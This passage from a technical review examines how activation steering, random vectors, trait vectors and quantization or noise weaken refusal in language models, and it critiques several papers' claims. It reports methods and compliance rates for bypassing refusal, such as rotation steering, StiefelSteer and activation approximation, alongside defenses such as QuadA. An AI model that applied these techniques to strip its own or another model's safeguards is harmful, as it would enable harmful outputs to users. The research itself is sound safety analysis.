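| Add $\alpha\hat{r}$ | $\lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,(\hat{r}\cdot x) + \alpha^2$ | Turned toward or away from $\hat{r}$ |
| Ablate $\hat{r}$ | $\lVert x\rVert^2 - (\hat{r}\cdot x)^2$ | Perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ |
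| Rotate | $\lVert x\rVert^2$ | Any angle in the chosen plane |

Ablation is a special case of addition, with $\alpha = -\hat{r}\cdot x$. It produces the shortest vector that can be reached by adding a multiple of $\hat{r}$ to $x$. If the activation had a cosine of 0.3 to $\hat{r}$, ablation shortens it by about 5%, so later writes gain about 5% in relative weight. That change is probably too small to cause the large loss of refusal that ablation produces.

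Vu and Nguyen showed that once the norm is fixed, addition and ablation are both rotations in the plane that contains the activation and $\hat{r}$. Ablation always turns the activation to 90 degrees from $\hat{r}$, while addition can turn it to other angles. With the same refusal direction, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 20% of harmful requests under ablation and 66% under addition, and Qwen2.5-14B with 3% and 72%, according to HarmBench, a classifier of harmful replies. For this direction, removing the refusal component was evidently less effective than reversing it.

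In the same test, addition and a tuned rotation had identical HarmBench rates, to four decimal places, in all six models. Length may have made no difference, but two separate interventions would be unlikely to match this closely, so the two procedures may have produced nearly the same activations.

Adding the same vector at the same strength can also produce different degrees of refusal on different prompts, a criticism made in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024). This is partly because how far the vector turns an activation depends on the activation's length and its initial angle to the vector.

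### Does Angular Steering change norms?

Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen's method, rotates activations within a fixed plane. The plane's first axis, $b_1$, is the refusal direction, and its second, $b_2$, captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. As the target angle moves around the full circle, models go from refusing to complying and back. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive refusal component.

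Dang and Ngo argue that the method's usual formula distorts norms and that this explains its failures, especially in small models. Their proof of the distortion, mentioned earlier, is wrong. Let $p$ be the part of the activation that lies in the plane. The formula is

$$x' = x - p + \|p\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

It removes $p$ and inserts a vector of the same length in the same plane. The rest of the activation, $x - p$, is perpendicular to the plane, so

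$$\|x'\|^2 = \|x-p\|^2 + \|p\|^2 = \|x\|^2$$

Vu and Nguyen's formula preserves the norm at every angle. Dang and Ngo argue otherwise by showing that $x'$ generally differs from $x$ at $\theta = 0$ and concluding that their norms must differ, but different vectors can have the same length. For example, if the part of the activation in the plane is (3, 4), the formula turns it into (5, 0) at $\theta = 0$, and both have length 5. In Vu and Nguyen's derivation, $\theta$ is the angle at which the activation should end up, so setting it to 0 aligns the activation with $b_1$ rather than leaving it unchanged. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* also treats the method as an exact rotation. Software could still depart from the formula, but Dang and Ngo's proof is about the formula.

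Selective Steering, the alternative that Dang and Ngo propose, differs in two ways that do matter. It rotates activations *by* $\theta$ instead of *to* $\theta$. It also acts only at layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have refusal components of opposite sign. Their experiments allow a partial separation of the two. The table gives harmful compliance according to HarmBench:

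| Model | Rotate to θ, selected layers | Rotate by θ, selected layers | Rotate by θ, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9% | 74.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 84.6% | 54.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% |

Dang and Ngo attribute the difference between the first two columns to preserving the norm. But both formulas preserve it, and the angle used was the one that worked best for Selective Steering. The same angle gives a different final position in each formula unless the activation starts at zero degrees.

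The replies also don't fit their explanation. After rotation to $\theta$, 97% to 98% of replies still contained refusal phrases, so the edit apparently didn't affect refusal. A badly distorted activation should have produced broken text instead.

The meaning of the angle may not explain the whole gap, though. Selective Steering usually worked best between 180 and 270 degrees, and Vu and Nguyen's method made Qwen2.5-7B answer a harmful request directly at 200 degrees. If the best angles for these three models were in the same range, rotating to them should have had some effect, and a software error would be a plausible explanation.

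The evidence for layer choice is better. The last two columns compare the same norm-preserving rotation, at the same angle, applied to all layers and to selected layers. Restricting it to selected layers raised harmful compliance by 30 to 43 percentage points. Steering the other layers seems to have damaged the text, so preserving the norm doesn't guarantee coherent text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all-layer steering eliminated refusal phrases, but HarmBench classified only 30.8% of replies as harmful. Another classifier, PolyGuard, flagged 98.1%, but Dang and Ngo found on inspection that it tends to flag incoherent text as unsafe.

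Their main comparison, in which each method used its own best angle, can't isolate the effect of length either. Addition and non-adaptive Angular Steering scored identically in all eight models, on all three harmfulness judges and on the count of refusal phrases. Addition normally changes an activation's length and Angular Steering does not, so either length had no effect or the two implementations did the same thing.

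### Other norm-preserving methods

Later methods rotate activations in different ways. Spherical Steering (You et al., 2026) turns an activation toward a target direction along the surface of a sphere. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), Spherical Steering acts only when the activation is close enough to the direction opposite the target. COAST, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), scales the activation to length 1, steers it while limiting changes to unrelated features, and then restores the original length. It turns activations less when they start with little of the target feature.

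*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* introduces StiefelSteer, which rotates activations within a subspace of several dimensions rather than a single plane. It learns both the subspace and the rotation without using a refusal direction to define either. The rotation leaves an activation's length unchanged but makes it nearly perpendicular to the original. StiefelSteer outperformed competing additive and rotational methods at eliciting harmful answers, so keeping activations at their normal length is not enough to preserve refusal.

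The reported advantages of rotation over addition are harder to interpret. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) uses rotation to defend a model against harmful requests and reports a higher success rate than with a matched additive update. But the two updates moved activations in visibly different patterns, so they differed in more than length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds a vector and then restores the original norm to keep the text fluent. In a pre-normalization model, restoring the norm can help only by changing the relative weight of what later layers add to the activation.

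Vu and Nguyen also rotated activations in a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. This is a weak control because an activation with 4,096 coordinates has such a small component in a random plane that even a half-turn moves it by only about 4% of its length.

### Experiments that change only the length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared changes in an activation's length with equally large changes in its direction. In Pythia-410M, a small model that uses LayerNorm, they moved every token's activation by a fixed distance at each of eight middle layers, either by scaling it up or down or by rotating it in a random direction.

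Rotating an activation harmed the model's predictions much more than changing its length. A displacement of 5, about 20% to 30% of the usual norm, raised the loss by 3.76 when it changed direction and by 0.70 when it changed length. At a displacement of 1, changing direction raised the loss 43 times as much as changing length. But changing length did more harm on a test of subject-verb agreement, where it lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing direction lowered it only to 87.9%. Length can therefore matter for particular behaviors even when its effect on overall prediction is small.

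A follow-up test is consistent with the idea that length matters because it changes how much later writes count. Vardhan and Teja reran the model with altered lengths but gave the blocks in those eight layers the same normalized inputs as in an unaltered run, so the blocks wrote exactly what they normally would. This removed only 29.9% of the damage. Most of the damage must therefore have come from adding normal writes to a stream of the wrong length, and from what later layers did with the result.

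The pattern did not hold in every model. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, changing length did about five times as much damage as changing direction at small displacements. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalization is responsible, but both types cancel any factor that scales the whole activation. The size of the displacement relative to the activations may matter more. If an activation is shorter than the displacement, shortening it by that amount also reverses its direction. This could also have happened in Pythia at the largest displacement, 20, since its activation norms were typically 15 to 25.

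Aparin and Gaintseva tested length more directly. They steered activations to a chosen cosine with a concept, then multiplied their length by 0.9 to 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the steered concept, such as sentiment or truthfulness, stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all multipliers.

Dilution is a simpler explanation for the effect of lengthening an activation than added capacity for other information. Later layers respond badly to an activation whose direction has changed a lot, and those responses carry less weight when they are added to a longer activation. The suggestion that length adds capacity is harder to support, because scaling enlarges the concept and everything else equally, and the next block receives the same input as before.

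Another of their comparisons seems to contradict this. When they added the same vector to every token, restoring the norm afterward made little difference to perplexity. The first token may explain the discrepancy. Its activation is very long, so adding a fixed vector hardly changes its direction. Steering every token to the same cosine turns the first token as far as the rest, which could disrupt the attention sink and would then give later layers much more abnormal input. This also fits their finding that rotating every token by a fixed angle hurt perplexity far more than addition with the norm restored.

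They also held both length and concept score fixed while turning the rest of the activation. Perplexity rose most when they turned it toward directions of high variance and least when they turned it toward random ones. Random directions mostly have low variance, so they should have raised perplexity most if unusual activations were the most damaging. This result doesn't refute the region hypothesis, which requires refusal to be more fragile than fluency, and neither Aparin and Gaintseva nor Vardhan and Teja counted refusals.

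### Very long activations and refusal

Some refusal experiments changed activation length substantially, but they always changed direction too. In the recurrent model RWKV-6, Bosco and Srinivasan added a vector with four times the norm of the residual stream. Harmful compliance stayed at its baseline of 47.5%, whether the vector pointed along a refusal direction or a random one. They conclude that the refusal direction was ineffective at that site, however large the added vector. But a perpendicular vector that large would shrink the original content to about a quarter of its usual size when the model next reads the stream. That should normally disturb the output, so the identical figures raise doubts about whether the edit affected later computation at all.

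Unusual lengths can also arise without steering. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines how small random changes to a prompt's text affect refusal. In about 1% of the altered prompts, the last token's activation had a norm of about 3,000 instead of 130. The safety classifier Granite flagged 65% of the resulting replies as harmful, but HarmBench flagged only 0.4%. This gap suggests that the replies were mostly broken text, which Granite, like PolyGuard, mistook for harmful content. A norm that large also resembles a massive activation. If it was one, the activation's direction would have changed too.

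The same study also tested ordinary norms, adding vectors about one quarter or one half as long as the activation. Harmful compliance rose or fell steadily as the strength of two safety-related vectors changed, but not when a random vector of the same length was used.

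## Adding vectors that have nothing to do with refusal

Adding random vectors longer than those in *Escaping Alignment* can make a model comply with more harmful requests. This is the main evidence that refusal might fail just because activations are unusual.

### Random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. They added each random vector at one layer, to both prompt and reply tokens. According to the February 2026 revision of their paper, harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model.

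In Llama-3.1-8B, adding vectors 0.75 times as long as the average activation produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell by less than 1%, so the model had not broken down. The judge's mistakes don't explain the result either, because people who checked 100 replies it had labeled harmful disagreed with only 6 of the labels.

Korznikov and colleagues left special tokens unsteered, including the one that opens the text, because this made replies more coherent. The added vector therefore did not directly disturb the attention sink at the first token. Some of the control tokens before the reply, where researchers usually measure refusal, may also have been unsteered. The vector would then have affected those tokens only through attention.

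When Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 vectors on a single request about bombs, Llama-3-8B was most vulnerable at layer 15 of 32 and much less so at later layers. The dilution described in the previous section can't explain this pattern, because the vectors were scaled to each layer's norm and so diluted activations about equally at every depth. But fewer layers remain to respond to a vector added later, and the late MLP blocks that write most of the refusing words may tolerate unusual input. Alternatively, steering at late layers may have produced incoherent replies, which the judge would have counted as safe.

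Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that correspond to recognizable concepts. The text of the revised paper reports that 353 of these features led to harmful answers on at least five of the 100 requests, but a figure caption gives the number as 668. The first version gave 668 in both places, so the caption probably wasn't updated.

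Both counts are less alarming than they sound, because they mostly reflect the average success rate and don't identify a class of especially dangerous vectors. If every pairing of a vector and a request had the same 4.6% chance of producing a harmful answer, about 490 of 1,000 vectors would succeed on five or more requests by chance. The actual count for random vectors in Llama-3.1-8B at the same strength was 387.

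A vector that defeats refusal on one request usually fails on another. If refusal depended on a single score, and each vector lowered that score by the same amount on every request, a vector that worked on a resistant request would also work on all the easier ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind. Dilution alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since all random vectors of the same length dilute an activation about equally and should defeat refusal on the same requests.

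Like random vectors, vectors built for a particular behavior can have uneven effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which examines how sensitive behavior is to changes in a steering vector, cites earlier work in which such vectors pushed the behavior the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs.

### Does a near-zero cosine rule out the refusal direction?

Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine of 0.027. They concluded that overlap with this direction was not the main mechanism and suggested interference with nonlinear circuits instead. But a small cosine can still produce a substantial shift if the vector is long. If $N$ is the average norm, $c$ the strength and $\phi$ the angle between the added vector and the refusal direction, the activation moves along the refusal direction by

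$$\Delta = c\,N\cos\phi$$

With 4,096 coordinates, a random vector typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, positive or negative. At strength 1, the shift is 1.6% of the activation's norm. Whether that is a lot depends on the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. If both averages have norm $N$ and their cosine with each other is $\rho$, the distance is

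$$\|r\| = N\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Korznikov and colleagues do not report this distance, so the table gives the typical shift for three possible values of $\rho$:

| Cosine between the two averages | Gap, relative to norm | Shift as share of gap, strength 0.75 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.6% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 8.3% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

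Suppose refusal stops halfway between the two averages, so that an average harmful activation has to cover 50% of the gap. In the most favorable case in the table, at strength 2, about 1 random vector in 85 would move it that far in the right direction. At strength 0.75, about one in a billion would, yet Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time.

The refusal direction could still explain that rate if many requests were close to the boundary. If all were equally close, their distance from it could be at most about 2% of the norm. Or a tenth of the requests could lie right on the boundary, where half of all random vectors would push them across. The same few requests would then account for nearly all the harmful answers, which counting harmful answers per request would reveal. Dilution brings activations a little closer to the boundary, but at strength 0.75 the refusal component keeps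 80% of its usual share.

The signs of the cosines are better evidence than their size. If features differed only in how far they moved activations along the refusal direction, the 30 most harmful of 1,000 should nearly all push the same way. If the features were also randomly oriented, the cosines of those 30 would average about 0.035 in the harmful direction. Korznikov and colleagues list seven of the most harmful features, with four positive and three negative cosines ranging from −0.022 to 0.024, roughly what unrelated directions would give. The reported average of 0.027 is higher than any of the seven, so the figures are hard to combine. The paper gives no cosines for the random vectors.

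All this concerns the difference in means, which may not be the direction that later layers actually respond to. Let $w$ be the direction in which a small change to the activation affects the refusal score most, and let $\psi$ be the angle between $w$ and the difference in means. Measured along $w$, the typical shift as a share of the gap becomes

$$\frac{cN/64}{\|r\|\cos\psi}$$

If $\cos\psi$ were 0.2, every percentage in the table would be five times as large. In the bottom row, a typical vector at strength 0.75 would then cover 41% of the gap, and about 11% of random vectors would reach the halfway point. So a vector nearly perpendicular to the difference in means could still disrupt refusal by moving activations along another direction.

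*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It measures how sharply behavior changes as the steering vector moves in each direction, which it calls curvature. Behavior changes far more sharply along a few directions than along the rest, and for refusal, some of those few undermine safety. Removing a steering vector's component along the sharpest directions barely changes its length or overall direction, so a component too small to show up in a cosine can have a large effect.

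### Vectors built for other behaviors

Tests of vectors for ordinary behaviors support the direction hypothesis more directly. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, these vectors usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. When the request also contained text meant to prevent refusal, some vectors raised harmful compliance by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

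On plain requests, vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made harmful answers more common, and vectors that pointed toward it made them rarer. The correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on the rate of harmful answers was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. But subtracting the component along the refusal direction from each vector reduced the average change by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

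Overlap therefore predicts which vectors do damage but directly causes only a small part of that damage. One explanation is that vectors with a component along the measured direction also tend to have components along other directions that affect refusal. The cosine would then be a proxy for all of these components. The paper also suggests that later layers may rebuild the component that the subtraction removed. Both explanations are compatible with a direction hypothesis that allows several directions.

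Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, added and subtracted vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. On plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vectors at strength 1.5 raised harmful compliance by 24.4 percentage points on average, while subtracting them at the same strength lowered it by 0.3 points. A vector and its reverse have the same length. If they are also nearly perpendicular to the activation, they lengthen and dilute it equally, so neither effect can explain the difference.

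Llama's results were different when the prompt contained attack text. Under one automated attack, adding the vectors at strength 1 raised harmful compliance by 14.3 points, and subtracting them raised it by 12.7 points. The length and region hypotheses predict an effect in both directions. But these figures average three behaviors in a model whose normal rate was only 1.5% across all the conditions tested. If one vector raised compliance only when added and another only when subtracted, the average would still rise both times, because the vector that makes the model safer can hardly lower a rate that is already near zero. Separate results for each behavior would show whether this happened.

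### Removing a harmful component, or adding a protective one

Li and Kasneci also searched for a better direction to remove from each steering vector. They trained it to restore refusal of harmful requests while limiting changes to the intended behavior and to refusal of harmless requests. The table gives average harmful compliance over plain requests and six kinds of attack:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
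|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The edited vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a separable component. If they are right, that is evidence against the length and region hypotheses, because the edited vector shifts activations about as far as before, yet the model still refuses.

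However, removing a component can also add something new. With $b$ as the learned direction, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

$$v^* = v - (b\cdot v)\,b$$

Unless $b$ is parallel or perpendicular to $v$, the subtracted piece gives $v^*$ a component that $v$ did not have. Take a vector with no refusal component at all, and let $b$ point 80 degrees away from it, tilted against the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. The result is

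$$v^* = \|v\|\,(0.97\,\hat{v} + 0.17\,\hat{r})$$

The edit keeps 97% of the original vector and adds a component toward refusal that is 17% as long. Training could find such a direction even if the original vector disrupted refusal in some other way.

Two results suggest that this happened. In both Qwen models, harmful compliance fell below its rate without steering, so the edited vectors did more than avoid damage. And when Li and Kasneci removed both limits while training a direction for Llama's corrigibility vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points, whereas the original vector had slightly reduced them. The method may repair the damage well, but it doesn't establish what caused it.

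### Steering toward compliance or JSON

*Steering Externalities* uses 400 plain harmful requests to test two vectors that a developer might add for ordinary purposes. The first makes models more willing to answer, and it raised Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%. This vector is probably close to a reversed refusal direction, because its training data contrasted refusals with compliant replies, although all the instructions were harmless.

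The second vector is a better test because it has no obvious connection with refusal. It makes models answer in JSON and comes from comparing queries with and without a request for that format. In Llama 2 7B, adding it raised harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5%. The strength of the added vector varied from token to token so that each activation's component along the JSON direction matched the average for prompts that ask for JSON. The region hypothesis does not readily explain this result, because the component had a value that occurs on ordinary prompts. However, that value came from the last token of the prompt and may be unusual at other tokens.

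The paper argues that both vectors make harmful prompts look harmless inside the model. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from layer 30, adding the compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful prompts into the harmless area, and adding the JSON vector moved 58.2%. But the plotting method, t-SNE, keeps neighboring points together without preserving distances, so a line on the plot does not correspond to a boundary in the full activation space. The similar percentages also fit poorly with the model's behavior, since the compliance vector did more damage than the JSON vector.

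The same paper suggests a sounder measure. If a linear score $w \cdot h$ separates harmful from harmless activations $h$, adding $\alpha v$ shifts the score by $\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$. Dividing that shift by the gap between the two groups' average scores would give the same comparison as the table of random shifts, without needing a plot.

The JSON vector may also work mainly by changing the start of the reply. *Steering Externalities* finds that steering changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. A JSON reply opens with a bracket instead of the apology that usually opens a refusal, so the format can keep a refusal from starting. This could happen even if the model still represents the request as harmful.

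Similarly, when Korznikov and colleagues steered with a feature for "brand identity", some replies opened with a disclaimer and then gave harmful content anyway. In those cases, a signal of harm apparently remained after steering but no longer led to refusal, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

### What general test scores miss

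The region hypothesis requires refusal to be more fragile than the model's other abilities. The small loss on MMLU seems to support this, but Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *PatchBench*. They tested methods that steer a model toward refusing harmful requests it had previously answered. For each such request, they also generated ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure.

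Canesse and colleagues tested a method that adds a refusal vector only when a prompt's activations match a chosen pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the MMLU score by 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighboring prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. In Gemma-3-4B, MMLU fell by 0.52 points and the share answered fell by 22 points. They did not test random vectors, but their results show that a model's behavior can change a lot while its MMLU score stays nearly the same. Korznikov and colleagues' MMLU result therefore rules out a general breakdown, but it does not show that random vectors affect refusal in particular.

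The capability checks in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* are even less reassuring. The paper describes performance as virtually unchanged, but it reports MMLU changes of 12.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, each of the four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, under every vector listed, so steering may not have been active during that test.

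Testing harmless prompts would also help explain the effect of random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues started from a harmful-compliance rate of 0%, so any change in the model's decisions could only count as a loss of refusal. If random vectors only made those decisions less reliable, the model would also start refusing some harmless requests. Some of Reblitz-Richardson's random vectors reversed most replies, which shows how unstable these decisions can be. Testing harmful and harmless requests that are equally close to the boundary between refusal and compliance would show whether random vectors specifically reduce refusal or make decisions less reliable in general.

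### The missing control

Korznikov and colleagues did not restore the original norm after each addition, which would have taken length out of the comparison. Aparin and Gaintseva give the formula for an added vector $\alpha s$:

$$y = \|x\|\,\frac{x+\alpha s}{\|x+\alpha s\|}$$

No one appears to have applied this formula to random vectors and counted refusals. If restoring the normal norm brought harmful compliance back to 0%, the norm would matter, probably by changing how much weight later layers' outputs carry. If compliance stayed at 4.6%, the unusual norm would not be the cause.

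Restoring the norm leaves the direction unusual, so separating the remaining possibilities takes two more edits. The table gives approximate values for a perpendicular vector at strength 0.75, relative to the original activation:

| Edit | Norm | Share along refusal direction | Rest of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | 1.25 | 0.80 | Unusual |
| Add it, then restore the norm | 1 | 0.80 | Unusual |
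| Add it, then restore the norm and the refusal share | 1 | 1 | Unusual |
| Only lengthen the activation | 1.25 | 1 | Normal |

If the third edit restored refusal but the second did not, the model probably complied with harmful requests because it had lost the refusal component. If it still complied, the cause would have to be the unusual activation itself or a refusal direction that the experimenter had not measured.

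Reversing each random vector would help tell the last two explanations apart. A vector and its reverse are about equally unusual, so under the region hypothesis they should defeat refusal on much the same requests. If an unmeasured direction is responsible, a vector that defeats refusal on a request should usually fail on it when reversed.

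## Rounding, zeroing and noise inside the layers

Random steering vectors appear only in experiments, but software that makes models cheaper or more private to run also disturbs activations. It usually does so at many layers, with errors that differ from token to token. If refusal depends on activations staying in their usual range, this software could weaken it as a side effect.

### Where the errors come from

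Quantization rounds numbers to a few evenly spaced values so that each takes fewer bits to store. Developers can round activations, weights, or the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. Rounding only the weights still changes the activations. If rounding turns a weight matrix $W$ into $W + E$, the output for an input $x$ becomes $Wx + Ex$.

Sparsification sets activation values below a threshold to zero, so the hardware can skip the weights that would have multiplied them. No single value changes by more than the threshold.

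Polynomial replacement is for private inference, in which a server computes on encrypted data. Addition and multiplication on such data take much less computation than other operations, so polynomials replace functions such as GELU, which some MLPs apply to each coordinate. An outlier can then cause a very large error. For example, the system MPCFormer replaces GELU with $0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5$, which gives 3.5 instead of about 4 at an input of 4, but 1,275.5 instead of 100 at an input of 100.

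### How one outlier sets the rounding step

Rounding is also vulnerable to outliers. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with this formula:

$$\mathrm{Quant}(x) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{15}{\max|x|}\; x\right)$$

The largest value sets the scale, with 15 levels on each side of zero. One step is $\max|x|/15$, and any value smaller than half a step in magnitude becomes zero. Li and Subramani found a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which makes a step about 533 and rounds every magnitude below about 267 to zero. In Llama-3-8B, the maximum is 40, so only magnitudes below about 1.3 become zero. True 4-bit rounding would be even coarser, because four bits can encode only 16 values.

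Real schemes do better partly because they usually round the normalized copy that a block reads. Without the learned gains, no coordinate of a normalized 1,536-dimensional vector can exceed $\sqrt{1536} \approx 39$. But normalization divides all of a token's coordinates by the same number, so an outlier stays just as large relative to the others.

Rounding sets fewer values to zero when each scale covers fewer values. Suppose one token has a normalized value of 39 and all tokens share one scale. Values below 1.3 in magnitude then round to zero. In an ordinary token whose values have a standard deviation of 1, that is about 80% of the coordinates. If the ordinary token has its own scale and its largest value is 4, the cutoff falls to 0.13 and only about 11% of its values round to zero. Some schemes give each group of 64 coordinates its own scale, so an outlier affects rounding only within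 its own group.

### Approximation in ten models

Zhang and colleagues tested seven approximation methods on Llama-3.1-8B, then simulated their errors with random noise in ten models. They kept the weights at full precision and disturbed only the inputs to the MLPs' two main matrices. They used a classifier to assess the replies to 520 harmful requests, and perplexity on Wikipedia text to measure general ability.

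The table shows selected results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns are estimates of how the error changes the vector entering an MLP's first matrix:

| Change | Perplexity | Harmful compliance | Length | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% | 0 | 0° |
| Smallest 10% of values zeroed | 8.05 | 5.00% | under −0.1% | 1° |
| Smallest 25% zeroed | 8.09 | 28.85% | −0.4% | 5° |
| Smallest 50% zeroed | 8.57 | 57.12% | −4% | 15° |
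| Polynomial replacement (BumbleBee) | 11.28 | 20.56% | +0.3% | 4° |
| 8-bit rounding (SmoothQuant) | 9.56 | 41.92% | +0.3% | 4° |
| 4-bit rounding (SmoothQuant) | 10.35 | 55.19% | +0.5% | 6° |
| Gaussian noise of 0.075 | 14.79 | 69.23% | +2% | 12° |

Zeroing a quarter of the values hardly affected perplexity, but the model answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. Zeroing 90% raised perplexity to 206, and the model complied with almost no harmful requests because its text had become incoherent.

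Noise of 0.075 produced the highest rate of harmful compliance, raising it from 0.19% to 69.23%, but perplexity also rose by 84%. Zhang and colleagues describe this increase in compliance as having "almost no impact on utility". That description fits Llama-2-7B much better, where harmful compliance rose from 1.34% to a peak of 56.73% while perplexity went only from 7.84 to 7.91. With noise at the first matrix, perplexity at peak harmful compliance was at most 14% above normal in five of the ten models and between 66% and 269% above normal in the other five.

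The rounding results are harder to interpret. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes each step about 17 times larger, but the error that Zhang and colleagues fitted rose only from 0.027 to 0.035, so rounding alone can't explain both figures. The fitted errors for BumbleBee and 8-bit rounding were almost the same size, yet rounding led to twice as much harmful compliance and lower perplexity, so the size of an error doesn't determine its effect on refusal.

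### Length against angle

The estimates in the table rest on a standard deviation of 0.35, which Zhang and colleagues give for the values entering the first matrix in Llama-3.1-8B. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds to the squared length and is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so

$$\frac{\text{new length}}{\text{old length}} = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{0.35}\right)^2}, \qquad \text{turn} = \arctan\frac{\sigma}{0.35}$$

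For $\sigma = 0.075$, the vector becomes about 2% longer and turns by about 12 degrees. Zeroing values that hold a share $q$ of the squared length instead shrinks the vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1-q}$ and turns it by $\arcsin\sqrt{q}$. If the values are Gaussian, the smallest 25% hold about 0.8% of the squared length.

These changes recur at every affected layer, in the copy that the MLP reads, and they alter the residual stream only through the MLP's output. Because the error comes after normalization, a change in length does reach the MLP, but a change of less than 1% is unlikely to be why a model answers 29% or 42% of harmful requests. These results are strong evidence against the simplest length hypothesis.

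Dilution is also too weak to explain the results. After a turn of 12 degrees, the refusal component keeps 98% of its usual share of the vector. The noise also moves activations very little along the refusal direction. With 4,096 coordinates, noise of 0.075 typically shifts a vector along any given direction by about 0.3% of its length. Even 32 independent shifts of this size would typically add up to only 2% of its length.

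The two main remaining possibilities are that later computation amplifies small changes in some directions and that the refusal mechanism works poorly on inputs unlike those seen in training.

### Early layers and similar prompts

Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the first few layers caused most of the damage, and errors in late layers caused very little. The sensitive layers were the first four in the Llama and Phi models and the first five to seven in the others.

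According to their text, they added noise from a chosen layer onward, but in their formula the noise runs up to a chosen layer. If the text is right, a run that starts at a late layer disturbs fewer layers, which could by itself reduce the damage. Early errors also pass through more layers afterward. The same amount of noise changes the direction of activations more in any layer where normalized values are smaller than average. The steering experiments by Korznikov and colleagues suggest a different pattern, with random vectors doing the most damage in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B.

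Zhang and colleagues also argue that approximation moves harmful prompts into regions typical of harmless ones. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the average cosine similarity among harmful prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and the harmful prompts overlapped with harmless ones in a two-dimensional plot.

Noise would lower this similarity even if it had nothing to do with harm. If independent noise is $s$ times as long as each activation, the cosine between two activations falls to

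$$\cos' \approx \frac{\cos}{1+s^2}$$

An $s$ of about 0.55 would account for the fall from 0.52 to 0.40 without any movement toward harmless prompts. A rise in similarity between harmful and harmless prompts, or a shift along a direction that separates the two groups, would be evidence of such movement. The first layer is also an odd place to look for it, since differences between prompts there may largely reflect vocabulary.

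### Training with the errors present

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, QuadA, exposes the model to the errors during safety training. It uses direct preference optimization on 73,900 examples while adding noise to the sensitive layers at the strength that had caused the most harmful compliance. An extra term in the training objective rewards similar first-layer activations across prompts.

Zhang and colleagues added noise to models' activations during safety training, then tested the models with the same noise. No model gave harmful answers to more than 1.05% of requests. Models that had the same training without noise gave harmful answers to between 36% and 81% of requests when tested with it. Safety training on clean activations gave little protection against disturbed ones, as the region hypothesis predicts. But noise during training could also have moved activations farther from the refusal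 boundary, which would help under the direction hypothesis too.

Training with noise only 10% stronger left harmful compliance between 22% and 62%, which casts doubt on how general the protection is. If such a small mismatch matters this much, a QuadA model should be vulnerable at noise levels slightly different from the one used in training. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that harmful compliance stayed low across the whole range they tested.

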